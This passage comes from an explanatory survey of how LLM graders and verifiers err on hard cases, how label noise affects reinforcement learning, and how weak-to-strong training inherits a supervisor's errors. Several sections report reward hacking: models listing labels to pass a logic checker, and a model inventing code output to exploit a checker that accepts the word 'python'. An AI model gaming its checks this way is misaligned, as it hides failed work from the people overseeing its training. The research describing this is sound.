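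Graders tend to solve a problem themselves and compare answers, which helps explain why difficulty mainly affects one kind of error, the rejection of correct solutions. A grader that gets a hard problem wrong will usually still reject a wrong solution, because there are many ways to be wrong and its own wrong answer is unlikely to match.

False positives depended much more on the model that wrote the solutions. In math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent. The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 applies only to Qwen2.5-72B in math, although Gupta and Joshi quote it in the same sentence as the two false-negative rates, as if they all described one verifier.

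Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the stronger model's wrong solutions didn't come from a harder set of problems. Graders also accepted slightly more of the right solutions when a stronger model had written them. But even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of Qwen3-32B's right solutions, J would be only 0.17 on those problems.

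Wrong solutions by weak models often contain errors that are easy to detect. When asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The grader caught the contradiction. A strong model is more likely to miss a case near the start and then reason consistently from there. When GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers, it found fewer of these flaws in stronger models' solutions.

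A gold set can therefore give the wrong false-positive rate even if its problems are as hard as those in the pool, for example if the expert checked solutions from last year's model and the pool came from this year's. Difficulty and model strength are also confounded in pooled results. Strong models make few mistakes on easy problems, so the wrong solutions there come mostly from weak models and should be easier to spot. That alone would lower the false-positive rate on easy problems. The pooled rate was flat, so another effect may have offset this one.

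Reasoning models were an exception. Zhou and colleagues tested two graders that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both made more false positive and false negative errors on harder problems in all three subject areas. For graders like these, estimates from easy gold labels would understate the rate of false positives as well as false negatives on hard problems. Two models from one family are a small sample, but judges of this type are increasingly common.

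False positives can also be more common on hard tasks because the model being evaluated behaves differently there. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tests only whether a proposed rule gives the right labels. Models trained against it learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of hard tasks. Such a shortcut is most useful when the model can't find the real solution, so it could raise the false-positive rate on hard tasks even if the checker doesn't change.

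### Worse than chance on hard questions

Zhou and colleagues also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right solutions a grader accepts and the share of wrong solutions it rejects. It equals (1 + J) / 2. For math problems that the models solved in 10 to 30 percent of attempts, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65, so J was about 0.30, coincidentally the same value invented for hard solutions in the last section.

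On math problems with a success rate of 20 to 30 percent, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet they graded almost equally well. On problems of medium difficulty, grading improved steadily with solving ability. At least for models of this generation, using a better problem-solver as the grader helped least on the problems with the least accurate labels.

On hard verbal-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, so J was negative. The last section treated this as a possibility, and here it is a measured result. A simple model of solving and comparing shows how it can happen. Suppose the grader accepts a solution only if it matches the grader's own answer. Let *s* be the probability that the grader solves the problem, and let *m* be the probability that its answer matches a wrong solution when its own answer is wrong too. Then

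false-negative rate = 1 − s,

false-positive rate = (1 − s) × m,

J = s − (1 − s) × m.

J is negative when s is less than m / (1 + m). If a question has k options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 incorrect options, m is 1/(k − 1) and the condition becomes s < 1/k. This means the grader does worse on the question than random guessing.

With three options, a grader that never finds the right answer rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. Many of the verbal-reasoning problems had only three or four options, and the affected problems were those the models solved less than 30 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues give essentially this explanation. In math, where answers are open-ended, m is close to zero and J stays positive.

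Wrong answers may also concentrate on one tempting option. In the extreme case, where they all fall on that option, m is 1 and J is negative whenever the grader solves fewer than half of the questions. A grader that solved 40 percent would have a J of −0.2, even though 40 percent is better than chance on a three-option question.

Graders must do more than solve the problem and compare answers. A grader that did only this would judge right solutions correctly with probability s, its chance of solving the problem, and wrong ones with probability 1 − (1 − s) × m, where m is the chance that its own wrong answer matches the solution's. Both are at least s, so it would grade at least as accurately as it solves. But *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and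 multi-step problems. A grader that accepts 83 percent of a strong model's wrong solutions isn't just comparing answers either, and is presumably swayed by a coherent argument.

### Graders with a reference answer

When graders have a reference answer, as they often do, a problem can be very hard to solve but not hard to grade. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Ten reasoning models then compared its answers with the reference answers. The researchers varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which gave 60 judge designs. The designs averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, and all 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers.

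For rule-based checkers, the form of an answer can matter more than the difficulty of the question. Even on the ordinary split of VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that see a reference answer, a standard rule-based checker gets only 66.95 percent of verdicts right, mainly because it fails on equivalent answers written in another algebraic form. The benchmark also has a harder split, VerifyBench-Hard. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 percent of right answers in math but only 35 to 58 percent in general science. In math, at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are right. Gold labels from math would badly understate how often such a checker rejects right answers in science, even if the science questions were no harder.

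Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested seven open models on samples from both splits. On VerifyBench, the easier split, the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 0.094 for the best judge, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, and to 0.908 for the worst, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. The smaller model accepted 78.6 percent of wrong answers and had a J of just 0.09, so even an easy gold set would show that its labels were nearly useless.

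A judge's accuracy can differ between the two splits even if difficulty has no effect on its error rates, because half of the answers in VerifyBench are right but only 29 percent of those in VerifyBench-Hard are. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 25 percent and a false-negative rate of 5 percent on both splits. Its accuracy would be 85 percent on VerifyBench and 81 percent on VerifyBench-Hard. If the two rates were swapped, its accuracy would instead rise from 85 percent on VerifyBench to 89 percent on VerifyBench-Hard.

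Larger drops in accuracy are harder to explain by a change in class mix. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark on which general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. A change in class mix like VerifyBench's moves accuracy by 21 points multiplied by the difference between the judge's two error rates. It would cause a 20-point loss only if one error rate were near 0% and the other near 100%. At least one error rate therefore probably rises on those hard items, but accuracy alone can't show which.

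In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the kind of error depended on the judge and the prompt. On the 124 answers where at least 90 percent but not all of the designs agreed, every error by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b was a false negative. Every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false positive, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers. Over all 600 answers, false positives made up 81.3 percent of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest, although overall accuracy barely changed. Error rates measured for one judge and prompt may not apply to another, even on the same cases.

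Even separate error rates for each level of difficulty would hide a lot of variation between items. Zhang and Martinez asked each judge for ten verdicts per item and found that the verdicts tended to repeat. On VerifyBench, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts contained no more information than one or two independent ones. Letting the error rates depend on difficulty didn't remove the need to model this correlation. A 20 percent error rate at some level of difficulty may therefore mean that the judge is nearly always right on four fifths of the items and nearly always wrong on the rest, in which case asking it again would fix few of the errors.

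### Ambiguous cases

Researchers often use disagreement between raters as a sign of difficulty, but disagreement can also come from ambiguity. A difficult case has a right label that a rater with more skill or time would find. In an ambiguous case, the labeling rule doesn't determine the label, so more skill doesn't settle it.

One of Zhou and colleagues' logic problems gives the premises that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth. The task is to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" to whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "Uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected a response that matched the official answer and gave "No" as the correct one. The models gave the official answer in only 12.2 percent of attempts, which puts the problem in the hardest group. But "No" is a sensible answer for anyone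 who assumes that mammals aren't reptiles. Clearer instructions about outside knowledge would probably improve the labels on this problem more than a better grader would.

A noise rate means different things on difficult cases and ambiguous ones. On a difficult case, the gold label may be expensive to get, but the weak label is still either right or wrong. On an ambiguous case, whoever writes the gold label has to choose how to read the rule, and a different choice would make some of the weak labels counted as errors correct. A high error rate on ambiguous cases may therefore measure a difference in how the expert and the grader read the rule.

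Vaugrante and Hagendorff sorted their 600 answers by how many of the 60 judge designs agreed and called the 47 with less than 90 percent agreement ambiguous. Switching to a different model changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points over the whole set, but by 12.7 points on the ambiguous answers, where it also reversed 36.5 percent of the verdicts. On average, the designs misjudged at least about 18 percent of the ambiguous answers. Their average accuracy of 96.5 percent means about 21 errors per design. At most about 12 of those can fall on the 124 near-unanimous answers, and none on the unanimous ones, so at least 8 or 9 must fall on the 47 ambiguous answers.

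Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers made the gold labels. They used the majority verdict wherever at least 90 percent of the designs agreed, and labeled the other 47 cases by hand. A mistake shared by all 60 designs would count as correct, so the experiment can't show that agreement guarantees a low error rate. The agreement was also between models, so it doesn't show which answers people would find ambiguous, or whether the 47 cases were ambiguous or just difficult.

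The same study has human ratings of how positive and how toxic sentences are, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.86 for positivity and 0.68 for toxicity. The models were also less accurate on toxicity. Their ratings differed from the mean human rating by more than half a point on average in 83 percent of judge designs, compared with 3 percent for positivity.

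More detailed prompts brought the models' ratings closer to people's on toxicity but made almost no difference on positivity. Much of the improvement came from designs that used a scale from −3 to 3, where a model could take zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". In those designs, some of the apparent error came from unclear instructions. But these results are averages for two tasks, so we can't use them to separate ambiguous sentences from difficult ones.

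### Cases that are hard for people

Human graders also make more mistakes on harder material. The rates at which Zheng and colleagues' first three experts all agreed allow a rough estimate of each expert's accuracy. If the experts worked independently and agreed only when they were right, each was right about 87 percent of the time on the flawed grade-school solutions (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.66, close to the share on which all three agreed) and 78 percent of the time on the flawed Olympiad-level ones. Their error rates would then be about 13 and 22 percent. Both are probably too low, because the researchers had discarded the solutions on which the experts never reached agreement. These estimates are inferred from disagreement, but they suggest that gold labels from grade-school problems would understate experts' errors on harder problems as well.

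The cases that are easy to judge differ between people and models, as do the problems that are easy to solve. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human and model ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Seventeen open models with up to 14 billion parameters then did the same.

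They then fitted an extended Rasch model, which accounts for each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, to each group's ratings. They counted a rating task as hard for a group if the group's ratings were further than usual from the model's predictions. This measures how erratic the ratings are, not how often they are wrong, and the researchers warn against treating it as a direct measure of difficulty or ambiguity.

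People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which were hard to rate (0.09 across all 6,400 combinations of summary and quality). Among only the experts and the models with at least 7 billion parameters, agreement about which summaries were good rose to 0.69, but agreement about which were hard to rate stayed at 0.09.

The researchers split each group's cases into easy and hard at the median. Their counts make it possible to work out what would happen if someone selected only the cases that are easy for people:

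| Quality rated | Hard for models, all cases (%) | Hard for models, among cases easy for people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 75 | 73 |
| Coherence | 35 | 28 |
| Relevance | 42 | 39 |
| Fluency | 49 | 46 |
| All four | 50 | 47 |

Selecting cases that people find easy barely reduces the share that models find hard. The reduction is smallest for consistency, which requires checking whether the article supports each claim in the summary. Cong and colleagues found that the number of digits and negations in a summary helped predict which consistency ratings would be easy for people and hard for models. For coherence, by contrast, people's ratings were more erratic than the models'.

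If graders' error rates follow the same pattern, a gold set of summaries that people find easy could give a fairly accurate picture of a grader's errors on the whole pool. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the study has no gold labels and used fairly small models. Choosing gold examples that people find easy would probably work less well with exam questions. Li and colleagues found that models seldom fail the exam questions that are easiest for students, and Zhou and colleagues' graders rejected the fewest right answers on questions that models can solve.

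## Systematic errors and what a strong model learns from them

Gold labels on hard cases would give the right error rates, but a correction can fail even with the right rates. Suppose 1,000 hard physics problems are about whether some quantity rises or falls, and "rises" is the right answer to half of them. A careless supervisor gets a random 30 percent wrong. A misinformed supervisor has a sign convention backwards, and gets the 300 problems where it matters wrong and the other 700 right. The right answers to those 300 are also split evenly between "rises" and "falls".

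Both supervisors have the same transition matrix, with probability 0.70 of a right label and 0.30 of a wrong one, so J is 0.40 for both. Suppose we train a student model on each set of labels, using forward correction with this matrix, and the student can learn to recognize problems that involve the convention.

With the careless supervisor, each "rises" problem has a 70 percent chance of the label "rises". The student fits that rate by assigning probability 1 to "rises", since 0.30 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70, and it gets all 1,000 problems right. With the misinformed supervisor, the label is wrong on every problem where the convention matters and right on the rest. The matrix can't produce a label probability above 70 percent or below 30 percent, so the student fits these labels as closely as it can by assigning probability 1 to the answer each weak label gives. It gets 700 problems right, the same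 number as its supervisor, and is fully confident in its 300 wrong answers.

The matrix still gives the correct overall share of "rises" answers. The misinformed supervisor answers "rises" half the time, and (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.40 is 50 percent, the true share. But this works only while the convention matters in 30 percent of the problems. In a pool where it matters in 60 percent, J for the same supervisor is −0.20 rather than 0.40.

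Asking more supervisors helps only with errors from carelessness. A majority vote of nine careless supervisors who err independently would be wrong on about 10 percent of the problems, while a vote of nine who share the misconception would still be wrong on 30 percent.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors in verifiers that reward a model's answers. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its chance also depends on the question or anything else about the answer, as when a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A model in training can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so the verifier's error rates can change as the model learns.

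### Random flips and repeated mistakes

Gupta and Joshi's survey uses this distinction to reconcile two seemingly contradictory reinforcement-learning experiments. In the first, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with known answers. They reversed the reward for every solution to a random subset of the questions, so that wrong solutions earned 1 and right ones 0. With no reversals, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 75.85 percent. With 40 percent of the questions reversed, it still reached 72.02 percent.

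At that rate J is 0.20. A right solution earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so training still favors right solutions. The reversed questions have nothing in common that the model could learn, and similar questions with the correct reward mostly cancel their effect. The model also had little chance to memorize them, because the 150 plotted steps cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 training questions. When the researchers reversed half of the questions, J was zero and training collapsed.

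The loss is small in points, but it is about two thirds of what correct rewards added. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers, and accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent before declining. Checking answers raised the peak by only 5.6 points over that run, and by 1.8 points when 40 percent of the rewards were reversed. These peaks appear to come from single runs. Tolerance to noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of questions reversed, where J is 0.40.

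Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the reference answers rather than the rewards. They started with a dataset that other researchers had built from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They inspected 20 of these answers and found that 8 were actually right, because some problems had several valid answers and the automatic comparison had missed some equivalent forms. They used GPT-5 Pro, manual checks and a second model as judge to remove 16.4 percent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, with its own wrong answers as the references.

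Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers grew. Averaged over five math benchmarks, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were. The model trained on entirely wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than that of the model trained on clean data, because it already tended to give the answers that the dataset rewarded. With several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

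Zhu and Kang also tried five changes to the training algorithm when half of the reference answers were wrong. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true noise rates. None of the five beat the standard algorithm by more than 2 points on every benchmark at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean data.

The true rates didn't help because one rate for all questions can't show which ones need training in the opposite direction. With a false-negative rate of 50 percent, forward correction gives accepted solutions a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. If the reference answer is the model's own mistake, a solution that repeats the mistake gets +0.5 and a right solution gets −0.5, so training still pushes the model toward the mistake. Egashira and colleagues describe the method's effect as essentially a change in the learning rate, which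 suggests another reason to expect little from it.

The same thing happened with people's mistakes. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction didn't consistently help, and with one model it performed significantly worse than the standard algorithm.

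### How far the two experiments disagree

Neither experiment tested how the difficulty of mislabeled training problems affects the results. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards regardless of question difficulty, and Zhu and Kang didn't compare easy and hard training problems. Zhu and Kang's largest loss, 11.4 points when every reference answer was wrong, was on AIME, the hardest of their math benchmarks. But AIME was used for testing, so this result doesn't show what happens when wrong labels are concentrated on hard training problems.

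The results are also closer than the titles suggest. Scores on MATH-500 fell by 3.8 points in Lv and colleagues' experiment, which reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and by a little over 3 points for the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested with 50 percent of reference answers wrong. These percentages measure different things, because a wrong solution is still correctly marked wrong unless it matches the wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a model trained on its own majority answers, where only 37 percent of the answers were right at first but 92 percent of the rewards were. So when half of the reference answers are wrong, probably much less than half of the rewards are.

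Zhu and Kang's experiments also don't show that patterned errors are always worse than random ones, because replacing the reference answers with random integers did more harm than using the model's own mistakes. With random integers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. But random integers are very different from random flips. A correct solution almost never matches a random integer, so J is close to zero, whereas it was 0.20 in Lv and colleagues' run with 40 percent flips. The two groups also used different starting models and algorithms, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the error pattern.

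Other experiments that used the model's own wrong answers had mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) sampled 96 answers to each selected question and used the most common wrong one as the reference. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Qwen's results may reflect its pretraining more than its tolerance for bad labels. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse.

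### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the pattern itself, because they varied only the pattern. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, a task that a program can check perfectly, and built particular mistakes into the checker.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common format for displaying formulas, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. The model could adapt because it had other ways to write the same solution. A grader that rejects an unfamiliar method of proof might do more damage, since some hard problems may have no familiar proof.

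Systematic false positives were more harmful. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6 percent with a perfect checker, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python". The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use "python", it learned to write code and then invent the code's output.

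The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce those wrong answers. In another comparison, accuracy stalled when the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted near misses on one side more than the other, even though it made fewer mistakes overall. Presumably, the model could then earn the reward most reliably by giving answers that were slightly off in the favored direction.

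These were artificial mistakes in a simple task, but they imply that an expert who checks a gold set of a few hundred easy solutions before training could find a low false-positive rate and miss a rare flaw that the model later exploits. More gold labels of the same kind would only measure the initial rate more precisely.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A misconception is most harmful if the student, or any judge giving a second opinion, already has it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

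*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no explanation. This difference in design gave some reason to expect the two kinds of judge to make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's most confident errors and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong verdict.

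| Comparison | Same mistake (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models on Helm | 60 | 33 | Kim and colleagues |
| Pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42 | 13 | Kim and colleagues |
| Language models on Jev's most confident errors | 96.0 | 50.3 | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Language models on the Decider's most confident errors | 86.5 | 47.9 | Rao and Callison-Burch |

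Kim and colleagues' expected figures assume that models choose evenly among wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. Some of the judges' shared errors may also be differences in convention. On most panels with graded ratings, Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did, which could happen if the human raters followed habits that the written rubric didn't mention. Whatever the cause, a second model is a much less independent check for correcting labels than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

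Models also give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B judge other models' answers without a reference answer. It accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B). Across nine judges, those more similar to a model gave it higher scores, even after adjusting for the model's accuracy.

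They measured resemblance as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each get 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 58 percent of the questions, because they are both right on 49 percent and both wrong on 9 percent. If they instead agree on 79 percent, the score is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

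### Whether sharing grows on harder items

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. This suggests that mistakes are more alike on hard questions, since most of the questions an accurate model still gets wrong are hard. But accurate models may also have more similar training data, which would make their mistakes more alike at every level of difficulty. Kim and colleagues' regression includes features of the models in each pair but not of the questions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

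Models that grade students' short answers provide more direct evidence. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each answer with item response theory and finds that the graders' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest answers to the hardest on both datasets. On one of them, even the grader that held up best got 12.9 percent of the hardest group right. When they graded hard answers wrongly, the graders tended to choose the middle category, and they often marked partly correct answers as fully correct.

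This shows that graders' errors on hard answers can follow a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that difficulty causes the pattern. The difficulty scores come from graders' results, so an answer that many graders misjudge in the same way counts as hard because of those errors. An independent measure of difficulty would avoid this problem. Zhang and Martinez collected difficulty ratings from their judges, but the ratings accounted for between 0 and 35 percent of the excess variation in repeated verdicts, and for less than 15 percent in four of six models. However, the judges rated nearly everything as easy, so their ratings were a poor measure of difficulty.

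Shared errors probably become more common on hard items, but this is an inference from related findings. If it is right, accuracy measured on easy gold labels will overstate a panel of judges' accuracy on hard cases. If three judges each err independently on 5 percent of easy cases, their majority vote will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they each err on 35 percent of hard cases and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote will be wrong 35 percent of the time.

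### When a student outperforms its supervisor

A strong student might also know better. In the opening example, a student that had learned the sign convention in pretraining might ignore the misinformed supervisor's 300 wrong labels. Burns and colleagues' experiments of 2023 tested whether this happens with language models. They had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels and have it label new cases. This model is the weak supervisor.
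2. Fine-tune a larger model on those weak labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Their main measure, *performance gap recovered*, is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the ceiling in the physics example is 100 percent, the careless supervisor's student recovers all of the gap and the misinformed supervisor's student recovers none of it.

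Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-2 to the GPT-4 families. On ordinary language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80 percent when they added a loss term that favored the student's own confident predictions over the weak labels. When predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. The models are old now, but most later work still builds on these experiments.

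The students copied some of the supervisor's errors. Their accuracy sometimes rose and then fell during training, which Burns and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the weak labels. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, which supports the view that a strong student's existing knowledge protects it from copying them. Burns and colleagues also cautioned that human errors could be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students.

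How much the student gains depends on what it knows that the supervisor doesn't. Goel and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found larger gains on tasks where the student and supervisor were less alike. If models' mistakes become more similar as they improve, this source of gains will shrink.

The student is more likely to copy the supervisor's errors when it has to learn whole solutions. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on weaker models' solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and it learned no mathematical reasoning. A flawed solution gives the student the supervisor's faulty reasoning to imitate as well as a wrong answer, whereas a student given only a wrong "yes" or "no" has to supply its own reasons.

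### Easy and hard patterns in the same case

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the gains to overlapping cases, which contain both an easy pattern and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these cases correctly, and the student learns from them how the hard pattern relates to the label. The student can then use the hard pattern on cases where the easy one is missing. The more overlapping cases the data contain, the more the student should gain.

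Suppose a weak grader can detect arithmetic slips but not circular arguments. Of 100 circular proofs in the pool, 80 also contain a slip, so the grader rejects those and accepts the other 20. A student that can recognize circular arguments is then trained on labels that reject 80 percent of them. It may learn to reject all of them, including the 20 that the grader got wrong. If only 20 of the circular proofs contained slips, the grader would accept the other 80, and the student would probably learn to accept circular proofs.

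Even with 80 overlapping proofs, the student might learn to look for slips, which predict the grader's verdicts perfectly. It would then copy all 20 errors. Overlapping cases let the student learn the hard pattern but don't ensure that it will. They are also a reason not to judge a pool only by its average difficulty. In a pool of very hard proofs with no slips, the grader would accept every circular argument, and the student would learn nothing from the labels about why circular proofs are wrong.

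### Limits on refining weak labels

Another approach lets the strong model revise the weak labels before training on them. In *label refinement*, the strong model sees some weakly labeled cases as examples and then writes its own label for a new case. The hope is that it can infer from the examples what kind of answer is wanted and use its own knowledge to give a better answer than the weak supervisor's.

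Somerstep and colleagues studied this mathematically. They assume that a model first infers a hidden concept, roughly the kind of task it faces, and then gives an answer that fits the concept. The weak labels help it infer the concept, but imperfectly. If the examples lead it to the wrong concept 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the refined labels follow that wrong concept, and refining more cases produces more labels with the same flaw.

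Under their assumptions, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels produces the right answers, even with unlimited data. They describe a procedure that would recover the right answers by working backwards from the distribution of the weak labels, but consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, training on refined labels also gave worse results than training on solutions by a more capable model.

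The proof does not cover the shift from easy to hard cases. It assumes that inputs with strong labels and inputs with weak labels have the same distribution, and the error remains even under this assumption. Using gold labels on easy cases and weak labels on hard ones would also break the assumption.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly how much of a supervisor's error reaches the student in a simpler setting. Their student fits a linear model to fixed features by least squares. Its average squared error is

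error with gold labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error, because no setting of its parameters can reproduce it. In one of their examples, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would arise if the supervisor's error split into parts of 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with gold labels. If the student filtered out the larger part, its error would be 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the supervisor's, but if it filtered out the smaller part, its error would be 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

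A more flexible student can fit the truth better, but it can also fit more of the supervisor's mistakes. In the physics example, a student that can't tell which problems involve the sign convention can't learn the misconception as a separate rule. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer errors. The results probably differ because Burns and colleagues' students began with much relevant knowledge and trained only briefly on weak labels, while Li and Cai's linear student has no prior knowledge of the task. Li and Cai's theory doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

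They also prove that unlabeled cases aren't enough to choose between supervisors. In one example, two worlds have identical inputs, weak labels and predictions from all candidate students, but the supervisors' ranking is reversed. Only gold labels can distinguish the two worlds. The number needed can be modest, because it depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. But their gold cases come from the same distribution as the rest, so the result gives no guarantee for a gold set of easy cases.

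### Whether a strong student makes noise estimates unnecessary

These results support an objection to estimating noise at all. If a strong student outperforms its supervisor anyway, the supervisor's exact error rate may not matter.

The objection is mostly right for training with random errors. As long as J is positive, a capable student can find the right answers without knowing the noise rate, and Lv and colleagues' results with Qwen fit this. But whether J is positive on hard cases depends on the supervisor's error rates there. Anyone who wants to know how many hard answers are right also needs those rates, however good the student is.

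Even a perfect noise estimate isn't enough to correct systematic errors. Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rates and gained almost nothing. The outcome depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the student will learn, which the noise rate doesn't measure. A strong student may ignore the pattern, as Burns and colleagues' largest students partly did, or reproduce it, as Zhu and Kang's model did with its own mistakes.

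Finding out which has happened requires gold labels on cases where the pattern appears. Burns and colleagues could measure how much of the gap their students recovered because they had gold labels for the test cases. In the physics example, if an expert checked only easy problems, none of which involved the sign convention, the careless supervisor's student and the misinformed supervisor's student would both score 100 percent.

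## Relabeling with models trained on easy answers

One kind of relabeling model trains only on the gold set, not on the weak labels, so it can't copy the supervisor's misconceptions from them. It then predicts the true answer to each case in the pool from the case alone. In the physics example, an expert would label a few hundred easy problems and fine-tune a strong model on them. The model's answers to the hard problems would then replace the misinformed supervisor's labels.

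This method needs no estimate of the supervisor's error rate, but the model has to be right about problems harder than any it trained on. The argument that it will be has three premises:

1. The strong model already represents the right answers to hard cases, because it learned the subject in pretraining.
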